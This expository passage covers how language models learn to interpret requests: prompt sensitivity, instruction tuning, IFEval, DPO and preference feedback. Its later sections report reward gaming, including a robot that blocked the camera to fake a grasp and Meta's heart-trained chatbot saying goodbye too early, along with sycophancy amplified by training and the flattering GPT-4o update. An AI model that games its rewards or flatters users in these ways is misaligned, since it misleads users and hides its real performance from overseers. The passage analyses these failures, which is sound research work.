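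According to Nguyen and colleagues, prompts now consist mostly of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, files explaining how to do particular jobs, and earlier messages, with relatively few worked examples.

In-context learning makes no lasting change to the model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes it as "ephemeral and memoryless", and limited by how much text the model can take in at once. An assistant therefore needs separate storage to remember a user between conversations. Usually, a program saves notes such as "prefers morning meetings" and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. If the program leaves out the note that distinguishes the two Sams, the model has to guess which one the user means.

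A saved note may also be out of date. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how much this possibility reduces the value of a task description in a simplified mathematical setting. Making a reliable description a hundred times more precise raised its value from the equivalent of about 6 examples to 106. With a 10 percent chance that the description was about the wrong task, the same change raised its value only from 4.1 examples to 4.7. Without examples to check the description against, even an ideal predictor cannot determine whether it applies, so extra detail barely helps. They recommend adding examples to any instruction that might be wrong.

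### Wording, order and long conversations

The same request in different words can get a different answer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote benchmark questions without changing the correct answers, and tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion weights. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording. It got at least one wording right for 99.2 percent of the problems, but every wording right for only 38.2 percent. Phi-4 solved several versions of a problem that asked for the total thickness of four books, but when one version spelled out the intermediate questions, it replied that it did not have enough information.

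A model can score as low as 38.2 percent on this measure and still usually succeed when a user rephrases a question. If it has a 95 percent chance of getting each wording right, independently of the others, it will get all of twenty wordings right only 36 percent of the time. Still, a low score means that one success is weak evidence that the next wording will work. Thakur and colleagues also found that stronger models lose more from rewording than they gain, partly because they have few wrong answers left to correct.

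Even text that gives no information about the problem can affect a model's output. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) reports that templates, the fixed wording around a question, influenced models' output scores more than the questions did. SHRDLU and Phoenix could not handle words missing from their vocabularies. A language model accepts nearly any wording, but users can't easily tell which wordings will cause errors.

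Conversations cause a further problem, because users often explain what they want a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and revealing them over several messages. Models averaged 90 percent when they received everything at once and 65 percent when they received it in pieces. Every model tested did worse, from a small Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and performance fell even in two-turn conversations. Once a model made a mistake, it tended not to recover. By the last message, the prompt contained all the necessary information, but also the model's earlier mistakes. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may be different for current ones.

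### What prompts leave out

Developers who build products on language models write prompts that have to work for thousands of users, and they forget to include some requirements. A prompt for a travel adviser may specify a friendly tone but not mention visas. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three such products and tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on prompts that stated only some of them.

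In 41.1 percent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. This share was highest for format requirements, such as beginning with a summary, at 70.7 percent, and was 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather. General knowledge of what people want covers the usual case better than the exceptions, which also made Cyc's axioms so hard to write.

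A model that meets an unstated requirement today may stop meeting it after an update. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Large declines like this were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem either. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, up to 19 in total, the models' success at following them fell by as much as 19 percent. Stating only the requirements a model was likely to miss worked better. Automatic methods designed around individual requirements raised accuracy by 4.8 percent on average, and the one used to select which requirements to state could also shorten the prompt by 43 percent.

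## Instruction tuning on many different tasks

A well-written prompt helps little if the model doesn't treat it as a request. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked a base model to translate "The dog runs." into French. It continued with "The dog runs after the cat". The model scored close to zero on most tasks that involved writing text when it received plain instructions like this one.

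Jan Leike of OpenAI gives a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 may instead write more requests, about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On a web page, such a request could easily be part of a list of exercises, where the most likely next text is another exercise.

The base model that wrote about the cat could translate. On a French-to-English test, it scored 7.2 out of 100 with no examples in the prompt and 34.7 with five. After instruction tuning on tasks other than translation, it scored 35.5 with an instruction and no examples.

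### How to turn datasets into instructions

Instruction tuning has four steps, which Wei and colleagues carried out as follows:

1. Collect tasks. They took 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 groups, such as translation, summarising, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.
2. Write each task as an instruction. Each dataset got ten templates, with gaps for the text of each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review that expresses a given opinion.
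3. Train the model to produce the response when it reads the instruction.
4. Test it on kinds of task that were not in the training. Before testing whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, the researchers removed every dataset of that kind. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, which are similar.

The loss in the third step is the one used in pretraining, except that the average usually covers only the M tokens of the response:

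L = −(1/M) × Σ log p(yⱼ | instruction, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

Here yⱼ is the token at position j of the response. If the response to a translation request begins with "Le", training makes "Le" more likely and another English sentence less likely.

Developers usually leave the instruction out of the loss because they are training the model to answer requests, not write them. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, found that including the instruction can help when the instructions are long and the responses short, or when there are few examples. Models trained this way fitted the training responses less closely but predicted new ones better.

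### FLAN and T0

Wei and colleagues' tuned model, FLAN, had 137 billion weights, and tuning it took less than 2 percent as many steps as pretraining. When neither model had examples in its prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten of them, FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with examples.

To check whether the instructions themselves mattered, the researchers tuned other versions on the same tasks without them. These are average scores on four groups of held-out tasks:

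| Training prompts | Test prompts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Name of the task and dataset | Name of the task and dataset | 47.0 |
| Name of the task and dataset | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Input text only | Instructions | 37.3 |

Practice at many tasks was therefore not enough, because the model also had to learn that an instruction indicates what to do with the text beside it.

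Tuning did little for tasks that already looked like ordinary text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronouns, most of which involved completing a sentence or passage. On the 273 Winograd schemas, the base model scored 81.0 percent and FLAN 80.8. FLAN could also mistake one familiar task for another. When a user asked for an answer in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead.

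A month after FLAN, a large group of volunteers published T0, a model with 11 billion weights (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*). The templates were written by 36 contributors in eight countries, who were encouraged to vary their style. The researchers kept four kinds of task out of training entirely. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

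A model can practise some tasks during pretraining, so tasks held out of tuning may not be entirely new to it. Sanh and colleagues point out, for example, that many websites list trivia questions with their answers.

The two teams got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes. Tuning helped the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion weights, but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse at held-out tasks. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity. But tuning improved T0, which has 11 billion weights, and also a version with 3 billion.

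Sanh and colleagues suggested two reasons. Their base model had spent most of its pretraining filling in missing text, as BERT did, and their templates were more varied. One template is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora, who quotes two questions, explains that duplicate questions can be merged, and asks, "Can I merge these two questions?" To answer, the model has to work out that it should compare their meanings. With more templates for each dataset, T0 did better on most held-out tasks and its scores depended less on the wording, whereas adding templates made almost no difference to FLAN.

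### More tasks and more kinds of task

FLAN's scores on held-out tasks rose as the researchers added groups of training tasks, and had not levelled off after seven groups. Sentiment analysis was the only group that barely raised the scores.

*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) extended the experiment to 1,836 tasks and five sizes of T5, the model family that T0 came from. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, each doubling of the number of training tasks raised scores by roughly the same amount, and only the smallest model peaked before it had all the tasks. Limited capacity is therefore a weak explanation for what happened to FLAN's small models, since T5 models of similar size or smaller kept improving with far more tasks. On tasks included in the training, scores peaked at around 200 training tasks and then slipped. Google also tuned its largest PaLM model,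 with 540 billion weights, on the 1,836 tasks, for an average gain of 9.4 percent according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024).

The number of tasks matters less than how different they are. Longpre and colleagues tuned the same 3-billion-weight model on several collections of tasks. The model scored 35.6 percent on the MMLU benchmark after tuning on Super-Natural Instructions, which has about 1,600 tasks. It scored 41.4 percent with FLAN's original 62 datasets and 50.3 percent with the new collection. Removing reversed tasks, such as writing a review to match a label, from the new collection lowered the score to 41.7 percent. A model trained only to label reviews can learn to output a label whenever its input contains a review. If it is also trained to write reviews, it has to use the instruction to determine which task to do.

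### One instruction for a dataset or one for each example

FLAN and T0 reused a few templates across each dataset. FLAN had up to 30,000 examples and ten templates per dataset, so one instruction could be paired with about 3,000 examples. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) contrasted this with data in which every example has its own instruction. They found that models tuned on the second kind of data were much better at interpreting implicatures like "I have to work".

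Instructions written for single examples are closer to what people type than instructions written for a whole dataset. A user might ask for a limerick for an aunt's retirement or ask why a program prints nothing, and few such requests fit a research dataset. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its customers' requests, and its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that people preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of FLAN and T0.

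Writing a new instruction and response for every example is slow and could bring back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, so developers began to have models write the data. Longpre and colleagues list two such collections from December 2022, including Self-Instruct, which has 82,000 examples. The Self-Instruct researchers in effect used in-context learning to produce data for instruction tuning. They started with 175 tasks written by people and put a few at a time into a prompt for GPT-3, which added new tasks to the list and also wrote the responses. A program discarded instructions that were too similar to earlier ones, and the researchers then tuned GPT-3 on the rest.

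Using a language model to write the training data made varied instructions easy to produce, but if that model misreads a request, its misreading becomes a training example. The new model learns the first model's habits of interpretation in the same way.

### How far to read beyond the words

Every training response reflects a decision about what the user meant. If a user writes "Fix the typo in the second paragraph" and the third paragraph also has a typo, someone who reads the request literally will fix only the typo mentioned, while someone who reads it more liberally will fix both.

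The two readers disagree about how often users who want both typos fixed would write this sentence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of users with two typos want both fixed and the other 10 percent want only the first one fixed. Those who want only the first one fixed write this sentence 90 percent of the time. Those who want both fixed write it 30 percent of the time, because they haven't noticed the other typo. By Bayes' rule, the odds are 0.27 to 0.09, or three to one, that the user wants both fixed, which is a probability of 75 percent. If users are careful, and those who want both fixed write this sentence only 3 percent of the time, that probability drops to about 23 percent.

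A model learns from its training responses how completely people state what they want, and it interprets requests accordingly. For example, a user might ask for one typo to be fixed in a text that contains two. A model trained on responses that usually correct both learns that requests leave things out, while one trained on responses that correct only the typo mentioned learns to interpret requests literally.

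Following instructions literally is sometimes useful. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, cites a 2005 experiment in which children copied everything an adult did to complete a simple task, including the pointless steps, while chimpanzees skipped those steps. Kumar argues that a readiness to follow instructions helps people pass on skills. Copying faithfully lets a learner pick up a method before understanding the reasons for it, and a model is often in the same position. It can't tell why a developer wants every date in a certain format, but the developer's software may break if the model switches to a more readable one.

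### Tests that a program can mark

Literal compliance is easier to measure than the ability to infer what users mean. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with 25 types of instructions that a simple program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas and ending with an exact phrase. GPT-4 followed every checkable instruction in 76.9 percent of the prompts, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 did so in 43.1 percent.

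Even these checks need some interpretation. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a program that checks for the exact characters will mark it wrong because of the added asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a looser score that ignores such formatting and can skip an opening line such as "Sure, here it is". But skipping a line can also let a response that exceeds a word limit pass.

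The test leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because nobody can say exactly what would count as following them. It also doesn't check whether a response is good. In one prompt, the model has to say who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. A response with the wrong name would pass if it stayed within the limit.

Some tests, such as Yang and colleagues' study of requirements that prompts leave out, measure how well a model infers what users want. IFEval doesn't measure this, so a model could get full marks on it without meeting any unstated requirement.

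The two abilities may also call for different training data. A model called LIMA became a capable assistant after tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. But *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that a smaller, better set of examples improved scores on knowledge and answer quality, though not on IFEval, where the full dataset did best. Following exact instructions seems to depend more on training on many of them.

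A program that can score responses can also reward them in training. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) reports that researchers have tried this to make models follow instructions more precisely. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a response meets wishes the user didn't state, so this kind of training may push models towards literal readings. Training can also give models habits that conflict with an explicit request, and *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether they can override those habits when the user wants something unusual.

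### What developers advise

OpenAI has said that it trains its models in how to interpret requests. *Using GPT-4.1*, its guide to a model family released in April 2025, explains that GPT-4.1 follows instructions "more closely and more literally" than earlier models, which inferred intent more liberally. The guide recommends specific, clear prompts and warns developers that they may have to revise old ones. For example, a developer might have written "Always check for flights before replying" and relied on the model to wait until the customer had given a date. A more literal model may search without a date.

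A year later, OpenAI gave the opposite advice for GPT-5.5, recommending that users describe the result they want and start with the shortest prompt that works. The blog gu-log (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that old prompts often spell out the process in too much detail, which can produce "overly mechanical answers".

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, and acknowledges that it may stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption. To address this, OpenAI suggests telling the model what it may decide for itself, according to the technology site kocpc. One suggested prompt tells it to infer the user's intent and the task's scope from the instructions and the earlier conversation, and to lean towards acting. In its guide to GPT-6.2, OpenAI also says that the model may propose a step and wait for confirmation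 when the intent is unclear.

These guides describe model behavior rather than measure it, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI was aiming for than of how well it succeeded. They do show that a more capable model does not necessarily interpret instructions more liberally, since GPT-4.1 improved on its predecessors and followed instructions more literally.

OpenAI gives ordinary users simpler advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, it tells them to expect to refine a first answer with follow-up messages. This suits people who work out what they want by seeing a draft, although models from 2025 did worse when they received their instructions in pieces.

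Companies also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Offering only one word to someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. If someone asks for help with the flow of an essay, rewriting its argument would be too liberal, because they probably don't want the content changed. Such rules leave a lot to judgment, and developers still have to turn them into training examples.

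### Tasks nobody programmed

Of the six old failures, instruction tuning helps most with the inability to handle tasks nobody programmed. A user can ask in plain words for something no developer wrote a function for, without having to phrase the request as a document for the model to continue. Tuning on varied instructions also makes the wording matter less. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings of one task on GPT-3, which had not been instruction-tuned, nine gave results close to chance.

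Tuning can teach a model to go beyond the literal wording of a request, but only to the extent that its training responses do. Like pretraining, tuning cannot supply facts about a particular user.

Instruction tuning may also make unwarranted interpretations more common. Some of FLAN's datasets allowed the answer "It's impossible to say" when a passage did not settle a question, but the templates were written to make the task itself clear. A model tuned only on clear requests is not trained to notice unclear ones. Unless someone adds examples in which the right response is a question such as "Which Sam do you mean?", the model learns to go ahead without asking.

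## Human judgments of whether a response met the request

Preference feedback only requires raters to compare responses and pick the better one. It can therefore be used for the many requests where people can't write the right response, as instruction tuning requires, or a rule that a program can check, as automatic rewards require. For example, nobody can say exactly what makes an email tactful, but a person who couldn't write a tactful email may still recognise one.

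### Learning a goal from comparisons

Researchers first tried this at scale on simulated robots and video games. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the reward is hard to write as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. A formula that only roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't always work either, since a person can't easily show a robot how to move a body very unlike a human one.

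Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgments, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

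To turn choices into a reward, the method gives each response a number r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B), and it gives the following values:

| r(A) − r(B) | Chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

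Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose two assistants respond to "Cancel my meeting with Sam and let everyone know". Response A tells the people invited that the meeting is off, and response B also makes up a reason. Raters choose between the two without having to explain what is wrong with the made-up reason. If the network gives A a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of −0.5, it predicts that 88 percent of raters will prefer A. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's actual choice. That is 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B, so an unexpected choice changes the rewards much more.

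### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model as follows:

1. Demonstrations. Contractors wrote responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors had also written most of the prompts, because few customers were typing plain instructions into GPT-3 at the time.
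2. Rankings. For about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses supplies 36 pairs.
3. A reward model. OpenAI took a tuned model with 6 billion weights and replaced its last layer, so that it produced a single number for a response instead of probabilities for the next token. It learned from the ranked pairs with the loss described above.
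4. Reinforcement learning. The language model responded to about 31,000 further customer prompts, and the reward model scored each response. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, then adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step needed no new human judgments.

In the last step, the model doesn't simply maximise the reward. For a prompt x and a response y, it maximises the average of:

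r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives the response, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the model from the first step gave it. The second term penalizes the model in training for moving away from that starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a response that has become 20 times as likely as at the start loses 0.3 points of reward.

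The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses much like the starting model's, and its scores for very different text may be badly wrong. Without a penalty, the language model could learn to produce strange responses that the reward model scores too highly. The penalty also keeps the language model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard tests, including translation from French to English. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the last step.

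### Direct preference optimisation

The best possible solution to this trade-off between reward and drift has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Training works like Bayes' rule, with the starting model's probability as the prior. If β is 0.5 and one response scores a point higher than another, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by e², or about 7.4.

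Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula in reverse. If the rewards determine the tuned model's probabilities, one can also work out the rewards from the probabilities. Each reward equals β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels out, since the preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the pairs, with this loss:

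−log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

Here σ is the logistic function, y₁ is the response the rater preferred and y₂ is the other one. Training makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂, and changes the model most on pairs it had ranked in the wrong order. The method needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion weights, it matched or beat PPO at summarising text and answering single messages.

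### Results and agreement among raters

Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 had the examples. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's responses included made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

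Some of this improvement came from the demonstrations. InstructGPT won about 73 percent of comparisons against a model of the same size trained on demonstrations alone. That figure is a better measure of what the preference feedback added. Tuning the final model took less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining GPT-3.

The raters who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time and liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group did. If two raters independently pick the better response with the same probability, agreement of 73 percent means that each is right about 84 percent of the time. The reward models predicted raters' choices about as often as raters agreed with one another. When Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into groups, the models were 72.4 percent accurate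 for raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6 percent accurate for the others.

People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better, though some of the changed judgments in the second group may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. The researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences. Many pairs of responses to an ordinary request differ only slightly, so a large share of the preference data may be close to noise.

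### Guessing what someone else wanted

A rater's choice is evidence of how that rater read the request. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters, who had not written the customers' prompts, might have misunderstood what the customers wanted. They asked raters to infer each user's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The raters could not see the setting in which a customer would use the response, and for most comparisons OpenAI collected only one person's judgment. Raters marked the intent as unclear for 7.9 percent of prompts in the test set.

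The rater guesses what the user wanted, and the reward model predicts what the rater will prefer. The language model can therefore become very good at producing responses that the reward model scores highly without getting any better at giving users what they want.

Even when raters represent users perfectly, training can exaggerate the majority's preference. In the earlier example, a user asks the model to fix a typo in a text that contains two. Suppose three quarters of users, and so three quarters of raters, want both fixed. The preference formula turns these odds of three to one into a reward difference of 1.1. If the starting model is equally likely to fix one typo or both and β is 0.25, training raises the odds of fixing both to 3⁴ to one, or 81 to one. The model then fixes both about 99 percent of the time, although a quarter of users wanted only one fixed. A stronger drift penalty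 would reduce this effect but also weaken everything else the model learns from the raters.

The guide for InstructGPT's final evaluations told raters to value a request for clarification when an instruction was too confusing. That helps only if the rater notices that the instruction is unclear. A rater who reads a request to cancel "my meeting with Sam" without seeing the user's calendar may not suspect that there are two Sams, and a response that reports the cancellation will look complete.

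### Responses that look right

Raters also judge the response by what they can see of it. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth. A theoretical paper, *When Your AIs Deceive You*, calls the general problem "deceptive inflation", in which training on what looks good to a person makes performance look better than it is.

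A rater who doesn't check the facts in a text has to judge it by signs of quality such as fluency, detail and confidence. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied too heavily on wrong answers that were confidently worded. Help from a language model made people better at checking claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong. If raters react the same way, preference feedback rewards a confident error over a hesitant correct answer, and tests that give no credit for "I don't know" add to this incentive.

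Raters don't always prefer confident responses, because they also follow instructions. OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility about what can be known. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters had favoured hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference. But InstructGPT was not reliably cautious. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Its hedging was partly a matter of style and was not limited to cases where the answer was in doubt.

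Models can also easily earn higher rewards by writing longer responses, which can look more thorough. A slight bias towards length in the reward can become a large one after training. Developers can guard against this by checking how closely a reward model's scores follow length before they use it. Researchers at Meta did so in a 2025 experiment, and their most heavily trained model's responses were only 2 percent shorter than before.

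### Why agreement earns a higher reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied how preference training can increase it. They added a user's wrong guess to factual questions, as in "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user got the higher average reward.

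Suppose a model endorses a user's error 20 percent of the time, and the reward is one point higher for endorsing the error than for correcting it. Under the formula for the tuned model, with β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 7.4, raising the rate to 65 percent. A model that was more confident in the correct answer and endorsed the error only 1 percent of the time would end up at 7 percent. Preference training therefore increases this error most where the model was already unsure.

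To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Whether preference training makes a model sycophantic therefore depends on whether the raters favour agreement.

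An earlier analysis of preference data, which the paper cites, found that people tended to choose responses matching the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters might prefer these responses because they seem kinder, or because the raters share the user's mistake and think the agreeing response is correct.

Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. In the example above, the penalty is one point, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. However, applying it requires a program that can detect when a response endorses a false belief, and responses often do so through their tone or what they leave out.

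### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involved users' own ratings. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

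The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. This explanation is plausible but doesn't show how much the buttons contributed, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data.

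Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the good results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when the test results looked good.

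Users know what they meant, so they don't have to guess as a contractor does. But they rate a response moments after reading it, usually before they have found out whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the update, that it had focused too much on this short-term feedback. Users' own mistaken beliefs also affect their ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts would produce more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent people. If they are right, developers could reduce sycophancy by using independent raters, but those raters may misread the request.

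### Hearts from Meta's users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured what happens when a developer gives users' reactions more weight. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a response, and do so for about one response in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that had learned from experts' judgments. They then tested three versions of a Llama model on real users, with at least a million prompts for each:

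| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The models became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The helpfulness scores came from the reward model, so they only predict what experts would have thought.

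Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained model learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes repeatedly. It did this most when the user's message was unclear, which is when a question would have helped most. Both versions trained on hearts ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a farewell is rewarded only where the user might want one.

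Users' later behaviour may be a better guide to whether a response met the request than their immediate reaction. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, and the same rise in thumbs-down with 7 percent lower odds. These are correlations, and people may return because they enjoy the chatbot's company rather than because it did what they asked. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single response.

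Developers can also use predicted satisfaction during a conversation. *Reward-Driven Interaction* (2025) describes a model that helps the voice assistant DuerOS decide whether to answer or ask a clarifying question. In a trial of 1,000 sessions, experts judged that users were dissatisfied in 310. Among general questions, the new model identified 15 of the dissatisfied sessions, compared with seven for an alternative model. These numbers are small, but asking when a misunderstanding is likely is closer to inferring intent than collecting hearts is.

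### Rubrics and AI judges

A written rubric replaces one overall preference with a list of criteria. For the message about Sam, it might require the assistant to cancel the right meeting, tell only the people invited and not invent a reason. A friendly tone could then no longer make up for telling the wrong people. But somebody has to think of the criteria, and a general rubric has the same trouble with exceptions as Cyc's axioms did.

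InstructGPT's rating guide was already a loose rubric. OpenAI told raters to reward a response for answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and to mark down rambling. When criteria conflicted, raters put helpfulness first while producing the training data, but OpenAI had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

A language model can apply a rubric far more cheaply than people can. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which people wrote only the rubric and a language model used it to produce preference data on qualities such as harmlessness. Shapira and colleagues see explicit rules and AI oversight as a possible way to avoid reproducing raters' preference for agreement. Whether this works depends on how the judge was trained, because one that learned from human preferences may well favour the same confident, agreeable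 responses. Müller and colleagues point out that AI judges inherit the failings of the underlying model, and that developers need to check their judgments against people's.

An AI judge can read much more background than a contractor has time for. Suppose a user asks an assistant to cancel a meeting with Sam. The judge can check whether the assistant cancelled the right meeting if the developer gives it the user's calendar and earlier messages. With only the request and the response, it can't tell which Sam the user meant.

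## Whether the ability comes from pretraining or from later training

Instruction tuning and preference feedback change how a model responds to requests. They might teach it to work out what users mean, or they might only get it to use an ability it had already acquired from ordinary text. If a base model can already interpret most requests, developers should be able to fix many misreadings with a few good examples or a better prompt. Otherwise, they need far more training data.

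### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean the later training. If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

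To test this, the researchers tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses, without preference feedback. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and they wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and at least as good as the response from DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65 percent.

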